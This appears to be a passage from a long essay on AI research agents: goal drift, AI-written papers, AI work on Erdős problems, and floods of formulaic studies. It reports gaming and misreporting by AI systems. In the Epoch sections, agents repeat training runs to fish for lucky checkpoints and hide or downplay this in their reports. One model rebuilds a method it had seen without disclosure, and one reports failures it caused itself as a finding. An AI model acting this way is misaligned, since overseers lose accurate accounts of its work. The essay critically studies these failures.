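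drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

Drift ranges from 0, when the agent keeps fully to its goal, to 1, when it abandons the goal completely. A fund with $80 in profitable stocks and $20 in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.2.

An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted under this pressure. Newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The newer models then took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and they could see its full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often had trouble returning to the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it reliably.

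In another version, the instructions were to reduce emissions for a fixed period and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into profitable stocks, but they did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluations responded to criticism by running new experiments but kept the paper they had already written.

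A short test of obedience would not have identified the models at risk of drifting. When Menon and colleagues gave the models two contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B usually followed its main instructions, although it drifted badly elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly on this test but drifted less in several of the long simulations. Inheriting a history had a different effect again in a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients ahead of more seriously ill ones. The experiments used only five or ten runs per condition, and the models were older than those in the shadow evaluations.

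Records inherited from earlier sessions could still explain part of the research agents' failures. The team's patch for the OpenClaw bug reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each time pointed the agent back to its own project files. Every new session therefore began with a record of earlier conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, since the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets. But even five resets could be enough to pass on a bad decision. The team could test this by stopping a run on its second day, giving one new agent the full record and another only the question and the raw data, and comparing how likely each is to try a new approach.

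One possible remedy is to keep the plan outside the language model. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code stores the plan and the model consults it. The agent's rate of abandoning its goal was 0 with the stored plan and 1 without it. However, Arjmandi measured abandonment against the plan that the complete system would have made, which the agent without a stored plan never saw and could hardly have followed. The main comparison used a single game, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. Storing a plan in code should help with page limits and deadlines, but if the plan is bad, it could make an unproductive direction even harder to leave.

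### How much two papers can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both questions came from machine learning. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote in his notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this comment out of a real review. An agent that had never seen that paper might reasonably have chosen a different point. Stephan Rabanser, one of the TabPFN authors, is also on the core team that ran the study. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they discuss this possible bias openly.

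I doubt either paper would have done better under blind grading, because the AI referees made many of the same criticisms. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the referees recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

The study also lacks a human comparison. The agents fell well short of a NeurIPS paper, but the original authors worked for months, and nobody knows what a capable researcher new to the question would produce in six days. To address both this problem and the bias, such a researcher could attempt the same questions, and the original authors could grade both papers without knowing which was which.

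### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. They could not use Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The closest later test comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. That technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. As in a shadow evaluation, the agents chose their own ideas, but a benchmark score determined success.

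Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement after adjustments for slower training and for gains that fell outside the task. Fable 5 achieved none, though Anthropic's restrictions may have limited its performance. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its report, while Sol left them out of its report.

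In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents reported negative results honestly. One likely reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents had a score to raise and could easily raise it by repeating a run. This is only a guess, because the models and instructions also differed. If it is right, a checkable goal makes success easier to verify but also gives an agent more reason to cheat.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. This is a clearer case of abandoning a hypothesis too early than anything in the shadow evaluations, because the original paper shows that the method works, so the problem was presumably in how Fable 5.1 implemented or tested it.

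Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average in an October round. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

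The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, fell short. Both rounds tested everyday work at Epoch, so they don't show how the newer models would do in a full shadow evaluation.

### ScientistTwo

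The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026), in which Google researchers gave an AI system problems from 107 papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences. In 86 cases, the system produced a method that beat the published one and wrote a complete paper about it. The median improvement was 7.7 per cent, and a few very large gains raised the average to 25.2 per cent. Each paper took two to three days and cost about $3,765. The system wrote its code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed in the shadow evaluations on a similar budget.

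Two AI reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, rated the results. ScientistTwo uses ScholarPeer to improve its drafts, so its scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer are more informative.

| Source of the problems | Stanford reviewer: human papers | Stanford reviewer: ScientistTwo | ScholarPeer: human papers | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
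| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| ICML 2026, highlighted papers | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

ScientistTwo has a clear lead only with ScholarPeer, the reviewer it trained against. With the Stanford reviewer, the human papers average about 5.8 across all three conferences, and ScientistTwo's papers average 5.7. The comparison also leaves out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo produced no paper. On the ICML problems, a second round of revision raised the ScholarPeer score from 6.9 to 7.6, while the Stanford score fell from 5.8 to 5.7. That drop is too small to mean much, but it suggests that the second round mostly made the system better at scoring well with ScholarPeer.

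These scores also call for caution because the Stanford reviewer was the most lenient tool in the shadow evaluations and recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that that reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". AI reviewers can also disagree with one another. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had several models review 75 AI-written papers and found that GPT-5.4 agreed only weakly with the others (correlation of about 0.32).

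The human evaluation is more persuasive. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with the human papers they were based on and rated the two groups equal overall, a much better result than two clear rejections. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of benchmarks and comparisons but rated the human methods slightly sounder.

The difference in tasks explains some of this. ScientistTwo starts from a published method with working code, established benchmarks and a result to beat. The original researchers have already decided what is worth measuring and what counts as good evidence, the decisions the shadow agents handled worst. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their system is better at refining algorithms than at finding fundamentally new theory. Even when a target is checkable, success depends on how demanding it is. ScientistTwo can succeed with any consistent improvement,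 whereas Epoch's agents had to match one particular advance.

ScientistTwo's scaffold also guards against several of the failures in the shadow evaluations. It lists the existing method's weaknesses, generates ideas to address them and ranks these by novelty. It tests each idea on part of the benchmark, and a critic then discards it, approves it for a full test or sends it back for more engineering work, so a promising idea gets several attempts before the system drops it. Each new round combines improved versions of earlier ideas with untested ones, so the system regularly returns to exploration. When a reviewer criticises the draft, the system can run new experiments or change the method itself. The search ends after a set number of successes or rounds, and if nothing has worked, ScientistTwo stops without writing a paper.

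The two studies differ in both task and scaffold, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Running ScientistTwo on the TabPFN question would help separate the two effects, since existing detectors would provide baselines to beat. The Personas question would be harder to set up because someone would first have to choose a metric for scoring answers.

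## The Erdős problems: correct answers and worthwhile answers

Experts who grade a machine learning paper have to judge both whether its claims are correct and whether they matter, and these judgments are easy to confuse. They are easier to separate in mathematics, where a conjecture is an exact statement, a single counterexample refutes it, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Since late 2025, companies and amateurs have been using language models to try to solve open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They now have many answers that are certainly correct, but only some are worthwhile.

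### A public list of open problems

Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, many in number theory, geometry and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Some became central problems in their fields, and others were soon forgotten. He offered cash prizes for some of them, with larger sums for the problems he thought harder or more important.

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the Erdős problems on a website. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105, of which 685 were open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The list is an attractive target for AI systems because the problems are short enough for anyone to paste into a chatbot, and a change of status from "open" to "solved" looks like a discovery. But according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh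 and colleagues, 2026), "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. This was useful because people had been wasting effort on questions already answered, though it was not new mathematics. Many more people then tried AI on the list, and the mathematician Terence Tao started a wiki to track the results. According to Scientific American, the wiki showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column after that October, mostly by searching the literature.

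### What 700 attempts produced

Feng and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, made the most informative early attempt because they also reported their failures. In one week of December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. An AI checker discarded most of the answers, and mathematicians graded the rest.

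| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers on which mathematicians reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| Correct as written | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were correct. Fifty of the correct ones answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had cited the published solution for five of these. It had worked out solutions to the other four itself, and people later found earlier ones. The figures don't give a success rate for the 700 problems, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that the AI checker rejected.

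Most of the misreadings arose because nobody had given Aletheia the site's definitions of technical terms. In other cases the site or Erdős had left out a condition. One of Erdős's papers misstates problem #75, although two others state it correctly.

Finding out whether a solution was new and whether it answered the intended question took longer than checking the mathematics. At one point nine solutions appeared to be new, but the number fell as people found earlier work. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem #1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem #397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

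Even the four new results were slight. Problem #654 is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical line, in pairs symmetric about the point where the lines cross. Any point on one line is equally far from both members of a pair on the other, so no point has more than about three-quarters of n different distances. The answer is correct, but elsewhere Erdős had asked a weaker version in which no three points are on a line either, and Aletheia got that version wrong when it tried it.

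Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. In their experts' view, none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and the right specialist could easily have found most of them. The solutions still have some value because specialists have limited time, but the project also took up a lot of specialists' time, some of it on 137 flawed answers.

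### A trivial answer and a real one

Problem #728 is a good example of how an answer can be correct and still worthless. It concerns factorials (5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Erdős and three colleagues asked how large the gap a + b − n can be if

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

The site's version required a gap larger than a multiple of log n, with a and b each at least a fixed fraction of n. Setting a and b equal to n trivially meets these conditions. Both sides are then n! × n!, so one divides the other, and the gap is n, far larger than log n.

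Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal statement of the question, notes that the site was showing a trivial version. The site's entry, reproduced in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, now adds that the authors "no doubt" had in mind a condition that keeps a and b below n by some fixed fraction of n. Solutions that meet this condition take some searching to find. One is n = 12, a = 9, b = 6, for which 12! × 3! is exactly 11 times 9! × 6!. Here a + b exceeds n by only 3, and the real question is whether that gap can grow as fast as log n.

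In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, who also worked on the DeepMind study, got a proof that it can from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the proof into ordinary mathematics. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k, and checks the division one prime p at a time. For each p, it writes m in base p and counts the carries when m is added to itself. The division works if, for every p, there are at least as many carries as factors of p in any one of the numbers m + 1 to m + k. Most values of m have plenty of large digits, which cause carries, and few lie just below a multiple of an unusually high power of p. Once M is large, the exceptions for all the relevant primes together are too few to fill the range from M to 2M, so some m in that range works.

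Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" and "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's users had reconstructed it. The method was close to earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, so it was hardly a breakthrough. But modified versions of the argument solved problems #729 and #401, and Pomerance extended his own work in response.

Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches the intended question. The literal wording is a proxy for the question, and a proof can satisfy the wording without answering the question, just as SAGA's molecules could satisfy an incomplete score. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture from its benchmark for this reason.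 The conjecture concerns how many different structures of a certain kind can satisfy a set of axioms, and the version given followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) recommends first proving easier, already solved versions of a problem. If one of those turns out to be false, a definition is probably wrong.

### From forgotten problems to famous ones

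By the spring of 2026, AI was solving much better problems. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the text of problem #1196, and it found a solution, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Price, Tao and six others then wrote a paper that also deals with two related problems, #164 and #1217. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports computer-checked proofs for all three.

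On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, problem #90. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. The model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

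Bloom had criticised people for using his list as a benchmark, partly because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But they describe the solutions to #90, #146 and #183 as a "watershed moment", because these problems were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

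Their own benchmark has 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose in advance as the most interesting and difficult of those still open. A solution counted only if it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal had a person produced it. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 in computing.

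The five include problem #1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks for a set of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, with the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two work, so 1, 2, 4, 8 is a solution for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

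AI has also settled questions far better known than most of those on Bloom's list. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample, discovered using Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture gave a simple test for when a polynomial transformation can be undone by another polynomial transformation. On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results from Astra, all with Lean proofs. The results of December 2025 were minor because those were the open problems that AI systems could solve at the time, not because mathematics produced by machines is always of low value.

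### Where the value comes from

Much of the value of the answers depends on the choice of problems. Bloom calls his selection of the 68 "very personal and subjective", and seven of them concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. An AI system scored on the number of problems it solves would do best by looking for the easiest ones on the full list. Weighting each problem by Erdős's prize money would help, but Bloom didn't simply follow the prizes. His selection includes many problems without prizes and leaves out some with large prizes.

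A problem's fame is also an imperfect guide to the value of solving it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture settled a famous problem, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

The method used to solve a problem may matter more than the answer. Knowing that the unit distance conjecture is false has few direct uses, but within days of the disproof mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result. Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *KI inspiriert Mathematiker* reports that an AI solution also inspired human mathematicians to refute a different Erdős conjecture, which was more than 50 years old.

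It takes time to recognise a new method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously hard problem may yield to a small change that everyone had missed. Astra's proof for problem #1 doesn't show how large n has to be before the numbers drop below a given fraction, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would fix this. Bloom found the argument more natural after recasting it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). Astra also disproved problem #74 in all six attempts, which on a first look contain three distinct arguments. A mathematician might learn much more from one of these arguments than from the others, but a checker that returns only "correct" would treat all three as equal.

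People can't do this work as fast as AI now produces proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 proofs with 722 accompanying papers, and it soon withdrew three of the papers over a misplaced minus sign. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* collects reactions. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, wrote that the release clearly included major advances. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers too vague to count as proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like "raw data" for now. Bloom has since changed the Erdős website to draw more attention to why statements are true and to stop people using it as a scoreboard.

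### Can AI pose good conjectures?

In all of these campaigns, a person had already asked the question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems, and that their benchmark doesn't test the ability to find questions. They cite Litt, who says that formulating the crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them.

AI systems have started to do some of this. Problem #1051 is to determine whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if the numbers in it grow fast enough. After Aletheia proved that it must, human mathematicians worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think on a significant generalisation, which became a research paper. Feng and colleagues write that the AI systems made major contributions to both formulating and proving the more general theorem. AI helped formulate a question that specialists thought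 worth publishing, though people were involved throughout.

*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (November 2026) describes a more systematic approach. Its workflow looks for where an existing proof uses each of its conditions, then tests how far the result still holds without them. The paper reports ten investigations, nine of which started from Erdős problems that already had answers. The ten investigations produced new proofs, extensions of known theorems and some conjectures that remain open. For problem #395, for example, the workflow proved that if n arrows of length one are laid end to end, each pointing randomly forwards or backwards along its own line, the chain ends within √2 of its starting point with probability at least 1/(15552n).

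Mathematicians often find new questions by weakening a condition in this way, and AM reached Goldbach's conjecture in the 1970s by similarly small steps. The newer systems can also prove some of what they propose, which filters out many false and easy statements. But a conjecture can be true and hard yet interest no one, and these conjectures are too recent to tell whether other mathematicians care about them. Researchers could get an earlier indication from a blind test that mixes the workflow's open conjectures with unpublished ones from specialists in the same areas. They could ask other specialists which conjectures they would spend a month on, then check a year later which had led to further work.

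## Mass-produced papers and the scientific literature

A computer can't verify that a vitamin prevents depression, or that a tax reform raised wages, the way it verifies a proof. Researchers in medicine and economics instead rely on statistical tests, which let through a predictable share of false results, and on experts, who have limited time to read. This worked reasonably well while each study took months. AI can now produce studies much faster, so the tests let through more false results in total, and experts have more studies to read in the same amount of time.

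### False findings and trivial findings

Suppose an AI system tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 per cent are true. Its tests detect 80 per cent of real effects (this share is called the power) and report an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. The system will confirm 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and report false positives for 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14 per cent of its 575 positive results will be true.

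A true result can still be worthless. If only a tenth of the true results matter to anybody, the batch of 575 contains 8 worthwhile findings. An expert who spends five hours on each result would need 2,875 hours to sort the batch, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

The usual way to reduce false positives is to require stronger evidence. The table shows what happens if the system applies a stricter significance threshold to the same data.

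| Threshold | True findings | False findings | Worthwhile findings | Expert hours | Hours per worthwhile finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 8 | 2,875 | 359 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 150 | 60 |
| Perfect test | 100 | 0 | 10 | 500 | 50 |

Lowering the significance threshold from 5 to 0.5 per cent removes nine-tenths of the false findings, but also loses three-eighths of the true ones. The time needed for each worthwhile finding falls a lot, but it can't fall below 50 hours, because even a perfect test would leave nine trivial true findings for every one that matters. A significance test measures how poorly chance explains a result, which has little to do with whether anyone needs it. In a large enough dataset, even a tiny effect will pass a very strict threshold.

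Researchers used to do some of this sorting in advance because research was expensive. A researcher who can afford only a few studies a year has good reason to choose hypotheses that seem likely and useful. If a quarter of those hypotheses are true, 84 per cent of the positive results will also be true, with the same 5 per cent threshold and the same power. When a test costs almost nothing, researchers have much less reason to choose carefully.

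### People who write papers with AI

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a good source of hypotheses that take little effort to generate. US government staff interview and examine around 10,000 people for it every two years. The data are free, and ready-made code loads them into analysis programs. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which make almost 245,000 possible pairs. If none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would still look significant at the 5 per cent level.

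*Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers, in 147 journals, that used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to some factor. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one batch of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the one at rank k:

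adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

Here m is the number of tests, and for m = 28 the sum in brackets is 3.93. The link with muscle mass ranked 15th, and its p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

The real number of tests is unknown, because researchers may have tried other factors and published nothing. Even if they had tried 100 factors and published only these 28, 12 of the links would survive correction for 100 tests. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for those links, but it doesn't establish causation. NHANES examines each person once, so its data can't show whether poor dental health leads to depression or the other way round.

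Many researchers also left out data without giving a reason. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used every available year. Two of the 14 linked this measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey covered 1999 to 2020.

The link to AI is an inference from timing. Suchak and colleagues did not test whether anyone had used a language model, and do not accuse individual papers of coming from paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts). The count had already jumped in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else probably started the growth. A later study, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, identifies 411 NHANES papers that study the same risk factor and outcome as at least one other paper. These rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while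 the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, so growing interest in the survey explains little of the duplication.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure AI use directly. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, and trained a detector on human-written abstracts and versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They treated an author as having adopted language models from the first abstract flagged as machine-assisted, then compared adopters' output with that of similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, by 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv, its biology counterpart, and by 59.8 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

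They acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause. An author posts more abstracts in a productive year, which gives the detector more chances to find signs of AI, so some of the apparent effect may arise because productive authors are more likely to be flagged.

Their finding on quality is more useful to anyone sorting papers. Human-written preprints were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference when their language was more complex, while machine-assisted preprints were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference followed the same pattern. Good academic prose used to be weak evidence of careful work, but editors can no longer rely on it. All these data predate models that can run a whole study, so they mostly concern help with writing.

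*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and classified 310,957 of them as using AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Compared with scientists who did not use AI, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers a year, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

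Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by placing each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measuring how widely random batches of papers spread. The AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than the non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, which would also explain the popularity of NHANES.

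These are comparisons between groups of scientists and papers, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully identify cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is also small, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books and newer work. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. AI can evidently widen a field when it supplies missing data, though it may narrow one when it makes existing data easier to mine.

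### A thousand economics papers

In all these studies, people still wrote the papers. In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched at the University of Zurich, software does nearly all of the work. The project's purpose is reasonable, since most government policies are never rigorously evaluated. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proposes a question, downloads public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, 11 models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and no model evaluates its own work.

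*An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes a project that would generate 1,000 papers and then turn to human evaluation. The project had 264 papers by 12 February 2026 and reached 1,000 by 13 April, adding about 12 a day between those dates. Stopping at a fixed number makes the experiment easy to analyse, but the project would have continued to 1,000 even if the first 500 papers had been useless.

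The judge is another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which compares two papers at a time. Its instructions favour new questions, credible methods and honesty about limitations. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) explains that the project ranks each paper by μ − 3σ, where μ is the paper's estimated quality and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, so a paper can't reach the top on a couple of lucky wins. Human papers from two leading economics journals win 82.9 per cent of their comparisons with the AI papers.

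In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) asked whether the AI papers lose because of their ideas or their execution. Two language models trained on the publication records of economics papers rated a short summary of each idea, and Gemini rated the execution. Across 912 AI papers and 41 human ones, the gap was 2.23 standard deviations in ideas and 0.90 in execution. Li attributes 71 per cent of the difference in quality to ideas. That figure equals the gap in ideas divided by the sum of the two gaps, so it may not reflect how much ideas and execution each contributed to the lost contests.

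The comparison is also less fair to the AI papers than it looks. Journals that reject most submissions had accepted the human papers, while the AI papers include nearly everything the system produced. The models that rated the ideas had learned to predict which journals would publish a paper, so papers from leading journals were bound to score well. A sample of ordinary human working papers would make a fairer baseline.

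Still, some of the results don't depend on the judges' taste. For example, 74 per cent of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24 per cent of the human papers. This method compares changes in outcomes between places that adopted a policy and places that did not. It is sound, but the system searches for policies that suit it, so the method partly determines which questions the papers address. The AI papers had about as many robustness checks as the human ones and were weakest at explaining why a policy had its effect.

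Zampa found that the AI papers did better on topics with a large existing literature, but found no such pattern among the human papers. With only 41 human papers, Zampa could easily have missed a real pattern.

Only seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8 per cent) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution, compared with 8 worthwhile findings among 575 (1.4 per cent) in the invented example. If an expert took five hours to read each of the 912 papers, they would need about 650 hours per good paper, assuming the AI judges picked the right seven.

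In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, Cowen (2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on errors in economics papers. Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of the project's papers. Every paper had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. *The Economist* and Refine, a company that sells AI checks of research papers, then examined 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. One in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, and *The Economist* warns against comparing them directly, but the gap is so large that the AI papers are very probably less reliable.

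### Responses from publishers

arXiv has changed its rules the most. In autumn 2025 it began to require peer review before it would accept review articles and position papers in computer science. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of the limit. It describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) adds that authors may have only three submissions active at once and that rejected papers count towards the total.

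The AI conference ICLR told authors in August 2025 that they must disclose any use of language models. AAAI, another large AI conference, added an AI-written review, without a score, to the human reviews for its 2026 meeting.

Journals have concentrated mostly on papers that use public datasets and on finding errors. Suchak and colleagues recommend that editors reject formulaic papers before sending them to reviewers, and they offer a template for the rejection letter. A companion article, *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025), describes how editors, reviewers and readers can recognise such papers. In July 2025 the *Journal of Global Health* issued *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* to prevent duplicate publications and the misuse of statistics in analyses of open data. By March 2026 several of the top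 five economics journals were trying out Refine, an error-finding tool, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). One of Refine's creators said it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed.

### Comparing the remedies

A submission limit is simple to enforce and works well against one person posting papers in bulk. At arXiv's limit of two a month, one person would need almost 42 years to post 1,000 papers. The limit does much less about growth that comes from many people each writing a little more. It also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record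 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the limit. One month is not much evidence, and the total might have been higher without the limit.

Avasthi objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteer moderators can spare. This is a fair criticism of the limit as a permanent rule, because a scientist with an automated laboratory may have five good results in a month, and the limit applies regardless of quality.

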